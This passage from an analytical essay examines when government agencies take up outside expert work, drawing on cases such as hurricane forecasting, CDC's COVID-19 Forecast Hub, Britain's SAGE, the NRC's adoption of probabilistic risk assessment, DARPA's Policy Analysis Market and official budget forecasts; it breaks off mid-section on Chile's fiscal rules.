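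Incentives probably helped make the Center's staff willing to use the model. Expertise doesn't explain their willingness, since intelligence analysts were experts too. The Center has public accuracy targets under a federal performance law, and in 2025 its error for 48-hour Atlantic track forecasts was 53.4 nautical miles, which missed the target of 52. A better model makes the forecasters' own results look better. Crowd forecasts offered intelligence analysts no such benefit. The DeepMind model also became one more input to a forecast that specialists still sign, so using it did little to lower their status.

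### How much is enough?

We can't determine the minimum number of experts an agency needs from this evidence, because none of it comes from experiments that gave agencies different amounts of expertise and recorded what they adopted. Surveys such as Amara and colleagues' study of Canadian officials can show a correlation between officials' backgrounds and their use of research, but not that one causes the other.

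How much expertise an agency needs seems to depend on how it uses the outside work. A city needs almost no statistics to keep using a better-worded letter. An official choosing between two programmes may need roughly what the Pakistani recruits learned, enough to tell a strong study from a weak one. Deciding how far to trust a new forecasting model takes much more, including people who can build a fair comparison and notice when the model fails.

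More knowledge doesn't reliably remove bias, either. Vivalt and Coville detected no difference in how policymakers and better-informed researchers responded to new results.

An agency can also borrow expertise. For example, someone at Colorado State University helped write the Hurricane Center's verification report. Jamaica's weather service did not have to evaluate the DeepMind model before Melissa, because the Center, which provides forecasts and warnings for nearly 30 countries, had already done so. But an agency that borrows all its expertise may not notice when the outside experts are wrong, as critics said of the US aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing over the 737 MAX.

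The Hurricane Center's example helps least with agencies that seldom find out whether they were right. A nuclear regulator sees very few accidents, so even an excellent staff could not check an outside risk estimate against hundreds of outcomes. The staff would have to judge the method instead, and neither the Pakistani experiment nor the hurricane record shows how much expertise that takes.

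## Do ties between researchers and officials increase uptake?

Contact between researchers and officials is the most popular remedy for unused research. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center worked with Google's engineers before they used the company's model, and the engineers and scientists at Lake Mendocino sat on one committee for years before the manual changed. The effect of such contact is hard to evaluate because agencies that are already interested in outside work tend to seek out the people who produce it.

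### Two communities or one network

In *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization* (1979), the psychologist Nathan Caplan argued that social scientists and policymakers live in separate worlds, with different values, rewards and languages. He drew on interviews with 204 senior officials in the US executive branch. A researcher gains by publishing something new and carefully qualified, while an official needs a usable answer before a deadline. If Caplan is right, a good study can go unused even when neither side is foolish or lazy, and people who understand both worlds should help.

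Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, described how networks of professionals he called "epistemic communities" can influence governments. Members of such a network have recognised expertise in some field and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. When a problem is new and technical, such as damage to the ozone layer, governments may not know what their own interests are, so they ask these experts to interpret the problem. The experts' influence lasts if members of the network gain positions inside ministries and international bodies.

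Caplan's theory implies that an agency needs translators and regular meetings, while Haas's gives more weight to who holds which post and whether the experts agree. Haas also thought the experts' influence was limited. He cites John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War. The study found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict.

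The evidence for Haas's theory comes mostly from histories of particular negotiations. Haas and his colleagues tried to separate the experts' influence from politics by comparing countries where an expert network was active with countries where it was not, and by tracing officials' beliefs over time. But Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later work had looked only at groups of scientists, and in single cases. Studying one successful network reveals little about how often such networks fail.

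### What officials report

In *The Extent and Determinants of the Utilization of University Research in Government Agencies*, Landry, Lamari and Amara (2003) used the survey of 833 Canadian officials mentioned earlier to look for more general evidence. They scored each official's use of university research on a version of Knott and Wildavsky's ladder, which runs from receiving research to being influenced by it in a decision.

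Officials used research more if they made more effort to acquire it, had more links with researchers, or worked in organisations that were more receptive to it. They also used it more when researchers had adapted their work for users. Whether researchers had aimed to advance scholarship or to meet users' needs did not predict use. Neither did the characteristics of the research, which fits the American city trials, where the strength of the evidence barely predicted adoption.

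This result is stronger evidence that ties help than the earlier survey of Canadian social scientists, in which contacts seemed to matter only on the lowest rungs of the ladder.

However, neither survey can show that ties to researchers cause officials to use research. Officials who already rely on research will meet researchers as a result, and some jobs call for both. Suppose that 100 officials work in technical posts, where 80 know researchers and 60 percent use research, and another 100 work in other posts, where 20 know researchers and 20 percent use research. Even if knowing a researcher makes no difference within either kind of post, 52 percent of the officials who know researchers will use research, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Analysts can correct for the type of post if the survey records it, but they can't easily correct for an official's curiosity or for a manager who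 encourages both habits. Each official also reported both their own contacts and their own use of research, so an official who wanted to appear open to evidence could have exaggerated both.

The wider literature has the same weakness. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) collected 145 studies, mostly about health. Factors related to contact and collaboration appeared as a help in 98 of them. Collaboration itself came up in 49, second only to access to research (65). Relationships with policymakers came up in 39, and relationships with researchers or information staff in 37.

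These counts show how often studies mentioned a factor but don't measure the size of its effect. Most of the studies recorded what people believed. Only 11 reported observations of evidence being used, and 14 reported documentary proof. Researchers wrote nearly all the studies and often outnumbered officials among the people questioned. Oliver and colleagues were suspicious of how similar the answers were across rich and poor countries and across health and criminal justice, and thought the studies' similar methods might explain it.

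More recent surveys have the same problem. *Perceived effectiveness of factors and intervention strategies for promoting evidence-based policymaking* (2026) asked Japanese policymakers, researchers and intermediaries to rate 25 factors. Only 15 of the 78 policymakers replied, compared with 25 of the 49 researchers. The average ratings all fell between 3.91 and 4.53, so on average respondents considered nearly all the factors about equally helpful.

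### Trials of knowledge brokers

A knowledge broker's job is to connect researchers with the people who might use their work. Brokers find relevant studies, explain them, and help staff apply them locally. Many Canadian health organisations had hired brokers with little more than anecdotal evidence that they worked. *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange strategies* (Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues, 2009) tested whether they did.

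A trial in 108 of Canada's 141 public health departments concerned programmes to promote healthy body weight in children. The researchers randomly assigned 36 departments to each of three groups. The first group had access to a website with research reviews and short summaries. The second also received seven weekly emails, each linking to a review relevant to the recipient's job. The third had the website, the emails and a broker, who contacted staff at least once a month, offered a one- or two-day site visit, and ran a regional workshop.

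After a year, the researchers asked how far research had influenced a recent decision, on a scale of one to seven. All three groups gave somewhat higher scores than before, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The researchers also counted how many of 11 well-supported policies and practices each department was using. Their model implies these averages:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
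|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 6.5 | 6.2 | −0.3 |
| Website and emails | 5.5 | 6.9 | +1.4 |
| Website, emails and broker | 6.5 | 6.1 | −0.5 |

The emails seem to have worked, and the broker seems not to have. But the broker group received the same emails, so for both to be true, the broker would have had to cancel out their benefit. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the broker's wider training diluted the message or slowed decisions. The result could also be due to chance. The email group started about one policy behind the others and finished less than one policy ahead of the website group, so some of its gain may have been a return to normal.

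The results also differed between departments. The broker group improved most where staff said their organisation placed relatively little value on research. Where staff said it valued research highly, the email group improved most and the broker group declined. Departments that already want evidence may only need someone to send it, while others may need a person to show staff how to use it. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing subgroups within a trial that had follow-up data from only 88 departments.

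The trial is weak evidence against ties in general, because one full-time broker served 30 departments, about 15 percent of the broker group never engaged with the service, and a year may be too short to build trust. But it shows that hiring an intermediary, the easiest kind of tie to buy, doesn't reliably change what an agency does.

A more intensive programme had somewhat better results. Williamson, Barker and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings*, worked with six health agencies in Sydney for a year each, starting at randomly assigned times. Staff became more confident in their research skills, and leaders reported better systems for using research. They also reported more "tactical" use, which is close to what Boswell calls substantiating use. Most other measures moved in the hoped-for direction, but the changes were not statistically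 significant. Meetings with researchers were only one part of a package that included training, feedback and a leadership programme, so their separate contribution is unknown.

The clearest experimental support for ties comes from a legislature. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly chose which congressional offices to put in touch with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices later reported valuing research more for understanding issues than the other offices did. This is evidence of conceptual use, and it is self-reported. Congressional staff also move between subjects more freely than agency staff, who have manuals to follow.

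Brokers may also have a drawback that these trials did not measure. In Scotland, a centre called EPIC advises the government on animal disease, and its brokers are working scientists who carry out research at the government's request. In *What policymakers want*, a study of how the centre's briefs are used, seven of 14 interviewees valued having such a broker, but two worried that brokers might compromise other scientists' independence. This concern is consistent with the trade-off Cash and colleagues describe, since a broker who makes research more salient can make it look less credible.

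### CDC's forecasting challenge and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Ties between researchers and officials can be impersonal. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a relationship with outside forecasters that consisted largely of a shared question, file format and scoring rule.

For the winter of 2013–14, CDC offered a $75,000 prize for predicting when the flu season would start, when it would peak and how bad it would be. *Results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* (Biggerstaff et al., 2016) reports that nine teams submitted 13 complete sets of forecasts. In the first round, only one of the 13 came within a week of the actual peak. The paper, which had several co-authors from CDC, concluded that the forecasts were not yet reliable enough for policymakers.

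CDC still repeated the exercise every season, and worked with the teams to decide what to predict and how to score the forecasts. By 2019, Reich and colleagues had compared 22 models over seven seasons in *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting in the United States*. More than half of the models consistently forecast flu one to three weeks ahead better than a baseline built from past seasons.

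This preparation proved useful in April 2020, when Nicholas Reich's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub with CDC. Any team could submit forecasts if it used the standard format. For each place and week, a team gave a range of possible values with probabilities attached. For example, it might give a low and a high number of deaths, and estimate a 2.5 percent chance that the actual number would be below the low one and a 2.5 percent chance that it would be above the high one.

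For most of the pandemic, the Hub combined these forecasts by taking the median at each probability level. If five models give central estimates of 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 3,000 deaths, the mean is 1,360 but the median is 1,000, so one extreme model can't move the combined forecast far.

The scoring rule rewarded forecasters for being both precise and honest about their uncertainty. For a single range, the score is:

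score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

Here α is the chance the forecaster gave to an outcome outside the range, and lower scores are better. A team that gives a 95 percent range (α = 0.05) of 800 to 1,200 deaths scores 400 if the outcome falls inside it. If there are 1,250 deaths, the team scores 400 + 40 × 50 = 2,400. A range of 700 to 1,300 would have scored 600. The Hub averaged such scores over several ranges.

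In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared 27 models and found that the combined forecast of deaths was the most consistently accurate. About a third of the individual models did no better than a naive baseline that assumed recent numbers would continue. An official who picked one team because she knew its leader could easily have picked one of those.

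Forecasts of cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 95 percent ranges contained the true number less than half the time when cases were growing in the big waves, which was when a warning would have been most useful. In 2021 the CDC stopped showing the combined case forecasts for more than a week ahead because too many results had fallen outside the ranges, but it kept publishing death forecasts.

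Withdrawing the case forecasts was a sign that CDC's relationship with the forecasters was working. Like the Hurricane Center, CDC had a running record of each product's errors and could drop one forecast without abandoning the rest. The intelligence agencies had no comparable procedure for the prediction market.

Every week, CDC published the forecasts it kept and used them to tell the public and state officials what to expect, a lasting change in the agency's routine. Their effect on decisions is less clear, because the main evaluations measure accuracy and don't identify decisions about hospitals, supplies or restrictions that would have gone differently without the forecasts. CDC also has limited power over such decisions, most of which belong to states and hospitals.

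### SPI-M and SAGE

In Britain, outside modellers had much closer access to the people in charge. In 2020 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers during a crisis. SPI-M, a subgroup of modellers originally set up to prepare for pandemic flu, reported to SAGE. It included teams from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick and other universities, alongside government scientists.

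SPI-M's teams ran separate models and met regularly to agree on a joint statement. They statistically combined their estimates of the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, and gave ministers a range. This resembles what the Hub did, except that SPI-M's teams also discussed the results and agreed on what they meant. SPI-M comes close to Haas's description because its experts shared methods, agreed on an interpretation and had a formal route into government.

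Access let the modellers get their work to ministers within days, but it could not make up for poor data. According to SAGE's minutes for March 13, 2020, data for the models had been arriving five to seven days late, so Britain probably had more cases than the group had thought. Because the epidemic was doubling every few days, the underestimate was large. SPI-M's teams all depended on much the same data, so their agreement was less reassuring than it seemed.

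Critics argued that the network was also too closed. The government did not publish a list of SAGE's participants until May 2020, and nearly all of them came from British institutions. That month David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which met in public. In *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021), two House of Commons committees found that British scientists and officials had shown a degree of groupthink in the first months and been too slow to learn from East Asian countries that were suppressing the virus. Haas argues that shared beliefs make an expert network persuasive, but they can also keep its members from noticing a shared mistake.

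The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has legal powers to obtain evidence, partly agreed. In its first report, on preparedness (2024), it found that groupthink had often undermined the advice ministers received before the pandemic. Advisers had too little freedom to dissent and faced too little outside challenge. The Inquiry also found that Britain had prepared for flu at the expense of other diseases. It recommended that outsiders regularly test the government's plans.

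The Inquiry's second report, on decision-making (2025), was more favourable to SAGE. The Inquiry judged that the group had given high-quality advice at great speed, and that ministers had made the advice less useful by not setting out clearly what they were trying to achieve. A modeller can estimate how many people will die under each of three policies, but can't choose among them if the government hasn't decided how to weigh deaths against closed schools. The Inquiry still wanted a wider membership, with open recruitment of experts and places for the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

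Close ties did not guarantee uptake. On September 21, 2020, SAGE advised the government to consider a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", to stop cases from rising. The government chose milder measures, and England's second national lockdown did not begin until November 5. SAGE had much the same members, chairs and route to the prime minister as in March, when the government followed its advice far more closely. But by September ministers were more worried about the economy, and the experts were more openly divided. The day before SAGE's meeting, Boris Johnson heard from several scientists, including Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan of Oxford, who opposed broad lockdowns.

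That meeting complicates the case for opening up a closed network. Including more experts makes it more likely that someone will point out a shared error, but it also lets a minister choose the expert who supports what he already wants. CDC avoided part of this problem by letting anyone enter and weighing every forecast by a rule fixed in advance. Ministers couldn't have used such a rule to decide whether to close the pubs in September, because the scientists disagreed about how much harm a lockdown would do as well as how many infections it would prevent.

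## When do crises and political openings lead agencies to take up outside work?

The same experts can have more influence at one moment than at another, as SAGE found in 2020. Political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives the best-known account of why timing matters.

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. In this model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding exist separately and combine unpredictably, so people don't always begin with a problem and then search for a solution. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes Cohen, March and Olsen's description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

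Kingdon sorted this mixture into three streams. The first is problems officials have noticed, often because of an accident or a shortage, such as the drought that made people question the rules at Lake Mendocino. The second is proposals, which specialists develop whether or not anyone has asked for them. The third is politics, including elections, public opinion and pressure from interest groups. Change becomes possible when all three meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe this policy window as often fleeting, and someone usually has to use it by presenting a proposal as the answer to the problem.

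Kingdon mainly explained which subjects governments come to consider. An agency may consider a proposal without adopting it, so his model covers only part of how lasting change happens.

The model is also easy to fit to any outcome after the fact. If an agency adopts a method after an accident, a historian can call the accident a window, and if it doesn't, the historian can say that political conditions weren't right. A proper test would define windows in advance, for example as every major accident and every change of government, and then compare how often agencies adopted new methods inside and outside them. The results would count against the model if agencies adopted finished proposals as often in quiet years as after accidents, or if accidents led to adoption just as often when nobody had a proposal ready.

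A single history can't provide that comparison. But the dates when American nuclear regulators took up probabilistic risk assessment are well documented, so we can at least check whether events happened in the order the model predicts.

### How to estimate the chance of a nuclear accident

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until Congress abolished it in 1974. It gave reactor designers a list of accidents it considered credible, such as a major break in the cooling system. Designers had to show that the plant could cope with each one, but nobody had to estimate how likely the accidents were.

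Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One of its main tools is the event tree. An analyst starts with a fault and, at each safety system, draws one branch for the system working and another for it failing. Multiplying the fault's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that accident.

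Suppose that a small pipe in a reactor leaks once in 1,000 years. Either of two pumps can keep the core cool, and each fails 1 time in 100. If both fail, the core melts, and the containment building lets radioactive material escape in 1 meltdown out of 10. Then:

frequency of a release = leak frequency × chance that both pumps fail × chance that containment fails

= 1/1,000 × (1/100 × 1/100) × 1/10 = 1 in 100 million per year

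This calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently, but one careless mechanic can disable both. If 1 in 10 pump failures has a cause that also stops the other pump, both will fail about 1 time in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, and a release becomes about ten times as likely. Analysts therefore also use fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

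Engineers had wanted such estimates for decades. According to *WASH-1400*, a history published by the nuclear regulator (Bartel, 2016), General Electric tried to calculate realistic accident probabilities in 1953 but gave up within eight months, partly because its statisticians and engineers didn't understand each other's fields. In 1965 an AEC contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophe at somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The lower figure implies that a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC didn't believe the estimates and decided not to publish the study they were meant to improve.

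### The Reactor Safety Study

The next attempt began with a political opening in 1970, when Mike Gravel, a junior senator from Alaska, asked to see the unpublished study. The AEC refused but committed to producing a new one. It looked for an outside leader to give the new study some independence, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work with Saul Levine of the AEC. The Reactor Safety Study was still only partly outside work, because more than 50 contractors and AEC staff took part.

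The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, published the final report in October 1975. Safety engineers had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, but the study found that small leaks mattered more.

Public attention went instead to the NRC's executive summary, according to which non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The comparison covered the 100 plants the NRC expected to be running by about 1980, but the team had studied only two reactors in detail. Critics suspected that the AEC had wanted an advertisement for nuclear power. *The Reactor Safety Study*, by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, confirms that some AEC officials had hoped to use the method to prove that reactors were safe.

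In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, told the NRC that many people thought the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. He wanted an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole report.

The Lewis group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. One reason was that nobody knew how to quantify failures with a common cause, such as the careless mechanic in the earlier example. The group called the study's executive summary a poor description of the full study. It also concluded that event trees and fault trees, with adequate data, were the best available way to estimate accident probabilities.

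On January 18, 1979, the NRC (1979) accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But in the same statement it supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking". Staff could use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, as long as the study's probabilities were not the main basis for a decision.

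Newspapers reported only the rejection. Wellock quotes Tom Murley, later a senior NRC official, who recalled "a chilling effect on the staff". Staff were formally allowed to use the method, but they had just seen their agency disown the method's most prominent product.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, pumps that supplied cooling water to a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The backup pumps didn't work either, because of a maintenance error. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as it should, but then stuck open and let coolant escape. Because the control panel was misleading, the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

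The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, and the Reactor Safety Study had identified both as important causes of meltdowns. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, adds that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its own inquiry under the attorney Mitchell Rogovin. Both inquiries recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

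The accident supported the study less than its admirers sometimes suggest. A single accident can't confirm that a probability was right. The study had also analysed a different reactor design, and Bartel notes that it did not identify the particular sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps. But the accident did support the study's ranking of small leaks above large ones, and the Lewis group and the NRC had already thought the method was good for ranking.

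The events fit Kingdon's model well. Specialists had a finished proposal, the accident created a problem that was hard to ignore, and two official inquiries provided political support. Officials' incentives probably changed as well. In February 1979, an NRC engineer who relied on PRA risked being associated with a discredited report, but by the end of the year the agency risked criticism for using PRA too little.

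The method might have spread even without the accident, though, as data and computers improved. The NRC had already endorsed wider use in January, and Levine, by then its director of research, had been trying to fill the study's gaps since 1976. But Wellock warns in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an article for the American Nuclear Society, that the method's eventual success has given histories of it a "narrative of inevitability". It is hard to say how much the accident sped up the method's spread, because nobody can observe what the NRC would have done with the same study and no accident.

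### Why general use took until 1995

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not adopt a general policy on probabilistic risk assessment until 1995, 16 years after the Three Mile Island accident and 20 years after the Reactor Safety Study. That is longer than a policy window is supposed to last.

Some of the delay was necessary because the original study had treated earthquakes, fires and human error inadequately and had considered only reactors running at full power. After the accident, the NRC's research office paid for work on earthquakes at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and on fires and human error at Sandia National Laboratories. Analysts also began using computers to collect and study failure data. Around 1990 the NRC completed an improved assessment of five plants, which drew on more than 15 years of new data.

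Meanwhile, staff used PRA to rank unresolved safety issues, judge how serious incidents at plants had been, and decide what inspectors should look at first. GAO's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a congressional audit from the mid-1980s, found that the NRC was increasingly relying on the method to supplement its traditional analysis. PRA also influenced several rules, though slowly. The 1975 study had identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule about it until 1988.

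In July 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that the agency's few experts in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and statistics were scattered and "generally ignored". Some staff quoted the probability of a meltdown to three significant figures, when even the first was rarely accurate enough to settle much. The committee also pointed out that guidance on the role of PRA, which the Commission had promised in 1985 to provide within 18 months, was overdue. Harold Lewis, who had led the 1978 review, was a member of the committee.

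In response, the NRC surveyed its staff and published the results in 1994. It received about 80 replies, nearly all from groups it knew were already using the method. Most respondents knew a lot about reactors, but about half had less than a year's experience with techniques such as fault trees, and about two-thirds had limited experience with related skills such as statistics. General Electric had run into a similar gap between engineers and statisticians four decades earlier. In many cases, NRC staff also had little or no formal guidance on how to use the method's results in a decision.

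By then a second opening had appeared, and it had nothing to do with an accident. In 1993 the NRC set up a group to look for unnecessary burdens in its rules. The nuclear industry was arguing that PRA could identify requirements that cost a lot and did little for safety. Kee and Johnson (2016) note that the NRC's plan for expanding the method also referred to a presidential order that asked agencies to consider risk when setting priorities. (The US order on frontier AI of June 2026 may have created a similar opening for AI evaluations.)

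The policy statement followed in August 1995. NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) reports that 12 of the 17 organisations that commented explicitly supported greater use of PRA and none objected to the policy, although one thought the draft leaned towards deregulation and another feared an extra layer of rules. The statement encouraged staff and companies to make more use of PRA alongside the traditional approach, as far as methods and data allowed, but did not require any particular application.

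The NRC took even longer to set up working procedures, announcing regulatory guides for putting the policy into practice in 1998 (NRC 1998). One of them explained how plant owners could use PRA to justify changes to the terms of their licences. This made PRA part of a routine that the agency and the companies already had. The policy has lasted. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) found that the agency had not revised the statement since 1995.

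Kingdon's model explains the revival of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in 1979 better than its slow spread afterwards. The Three Mile Island accident led the NRC to consider PRA almost at once, but the agency still had to collect data, train staff and write guidance. Companies that hoped to save money provided the final push, which suggests that a method spreads further when the people it affects also expect to gain from it.

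### The Policy Analysis Market

Political attention can also destroy a project. In 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental research for the Pentagon, began paying for work on prediction markets. DARPA's programme page, *FutureMap*, gave the aim as "avoiding surprise and predicting future events". After the September 11 attacks that year, few problems mattered more to the US government.

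The best-known project was the Policy Analysis Market. Hanson, who helped design it and so is not a neutral source, describes it in detail in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how the withdrawal of American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. The designers planned to begin in September 2003 with 100 testers, each given $100, and to open the market to the public in January 2004.

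On July 28, 2003, two senators accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks. In a letter quoted in Internet News' *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*, they called the project "terrorism betting parlors". The Pentagon cancelled it the next morning. According to Hanson, nobody in Congress had asked whether the accusation was true or whether the designers could remove the offensive parts.

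Hanson calls the senators' accusation false, and it was exaggerated, since the main contracts concerned broad trends. But it had some basis, because the project's website had included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as sample bets. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) also describes the proposed contracts as potentially covering specific events.

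Hanson later examined 396 articles about the affair. According to the abstract, reproduced in the blog post *terrorism futures*, he compared the articles' attitudes with signs that their writers were well informed, such as mentioning someone with first-hand knowledge. The paper's title gives his conclusion, that the informed press favoured the market. Econlib (2005) treats this as confirmation that the earliest coverage was the most hostile. The finding is about journalists' opinions, so it can't show that the market would have worked.

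Little other evidence could show that either. The designers' trading system had been more accurate in laboratory experiments than the alternatives they tested, but an earlier version had attracted only about a dozen trades when a dozen students tried it for several days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The market also had no committed user. The designers had considered running it inside government, but legal problems made that difficult and no single agency was strongly interested. Its funding was already in danger because privacy concerns about a different project had led the Senate to vote to cut off funding for the DARPA office that ran the programme.

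In Kingdon's terms, a problem and a proposal were ready but the politics were hostile. That explanation would fit almost any failure, which is why windows need to be defined in advance. A comparison with PRA in January 1979 is more informative. Like the market in July 2003, PRA had just become a public embarrassment, but it had a research director who kept working on it, an expert review that praised the method, and a regulator that still wanted to use parts of it. Similar allies might at least have persuaded the Pentagon to wait more than a day before cancelling the market.

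The cases also differ in other ways. Many people find it repugnant to profit from a killing, and no expert review would have changed that. The intelligence agencies' later market largely avoided this objection because it was classified and used points instead of money.

### What an opening supplies

A crisis can bring attention, political support and a reason to depart from normal practice. It can also give officials more reason to fear blame for ignoring a method than for using it, but it can't quickly provide trained staff or reliable data. The NRC had all the political support it needed by the end of 1979, yet 12 years later its advisers were still complaining that nobody listened to its experts.

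Agencies seem best prepared when someone has already tried a method, people inside the agency understand it, and an office is willing to keep it going. CDC's flu challenges provided this preparation for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. At Lake Mendocino, by contrast, a dry spell exposed the problem before anyone had a tested solution, so the first step was to form a committee.

Sometimes no proposal is ready. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) criticises Kingdon's framework for assuming that specialists have worked out a viable option by the time a window opens, and for overlooking situations in which too little is known. An agency in that position may commission research, as the AEC did after Gravel's request, or seize on whatever is available.

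In a crisis, an agency may adopt a bad proposal because it is the one available. The NRC was fortunate that hostile reviewers had examined the Reactor Safety Study only months before Three Mile Island. When the inquiries into the accident called for wider use of the method, the agency already knew which of the study's numbers not to trust.

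## Can law make an agency use outside judgements, and when does reliance go too far?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1995 policy encouraged its staff to use probabilistic risk assessment but did not require them to. A legislature that wants more certainty can order an agency to use outside work. The degree of obligation varies. An agency may follow outside judgements by custom, follow them because a law requires it, have to consider them but remain free to reject them, or let outsiders make the judgement in its place.

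### Custom: Canada's budget forecasts

A government needs to estimate economic growth to plan a budget, because growth brings in taxes. Canada's finance department takes this estimate from outsiders. It regularly surveys about 15 private forecasters on growth, unemployment and interest rates, according to its *Department of Finance Survey of Private Sector Economic Forecasters*. The department has based its fiscal planning on the average of their forecasts since the 1994 budget, and says this brings "an element of independence" into its forecast. In the *March 2026 Department of Finance Private Sector Survey*, the average growth forecast was 1.1 percent for 2026 and 1.9 percent for 2027.

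This custom has lasted more than 30 years, under both Liberal and Conservative governments, probably in part because the department needs a growth figure for every budget anyway. The average goes into a document that already exists, as with the reworded letters that American cities kept. A minister who replaced the average with a more optimistic number would also have to explain why.

The custom covers only the first step of the forecast. IFSD, a fiscal policy institute at the University of Ottawa, complains that the department turns the averages into forecasts of taxable income and spending that the public never sees. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the department reintroduces optimism at that stage. Private forecasters also make mistakes. Investment Executive reports that they consistently underestimated Canada's growth before the global financial crisis, which gave the government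 repeated surprise surpluses. Finance ministers had little reason to object to these underestimates.

### How optimistic are official forecasts?

Governments that make their own forecasts tend to err the other way. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments overestimated both their budget balances and their growth:

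| Years ahead | Budget balance too high by (% of GDP) | Growth too high by (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

All forecasters make bigger errors further ahead, but an unbiased forecaster's errors roughly cancel out. The governments' errors did not, and they were worse in booms, when governments assumed that the boom would last. Each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget by about half a percent of GDP. American and British budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 percent of GDP, about the size of the two countries' average deficits. In effect, both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear, which made spending cuts and tax rises look unnecessary.

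A legal limit on deficits doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. Under the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. A government above the limit can forecast that its deficit will soon shrink instead of changing its policies. Frankel found that countries under the pact were more optimistic than other countries by 0.9 percent of GDP when forecasting their budgets two years ahead. The differences at one and three years were smaller and not statistically significant.

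Frankel also concludes that euro countries' forecasts were more strongly tied to booms than other countries' were. His evidence here is weaker, because the relevant regressions have no separate term for booms outside the euro area, and his results for the whole sample also show optimism rising in booms. But *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, his later paper with Jesse Schreger, supports the suspicion that governments were forecasting with the limit in mind. It reports that most euro countries with deficits above 3 percent predicted a fall below that level every year until the crisis of 2010.

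### Legal duties in Chile and the European Union

Chile took the crucial estimates away from its finance ministry. Since 2000 the government has had to set a target for its structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if the economy and the price of copper, Chile's main export, were at their long-run levels:

structural balance = actual balance − temporary revenue from high growth and copper prices

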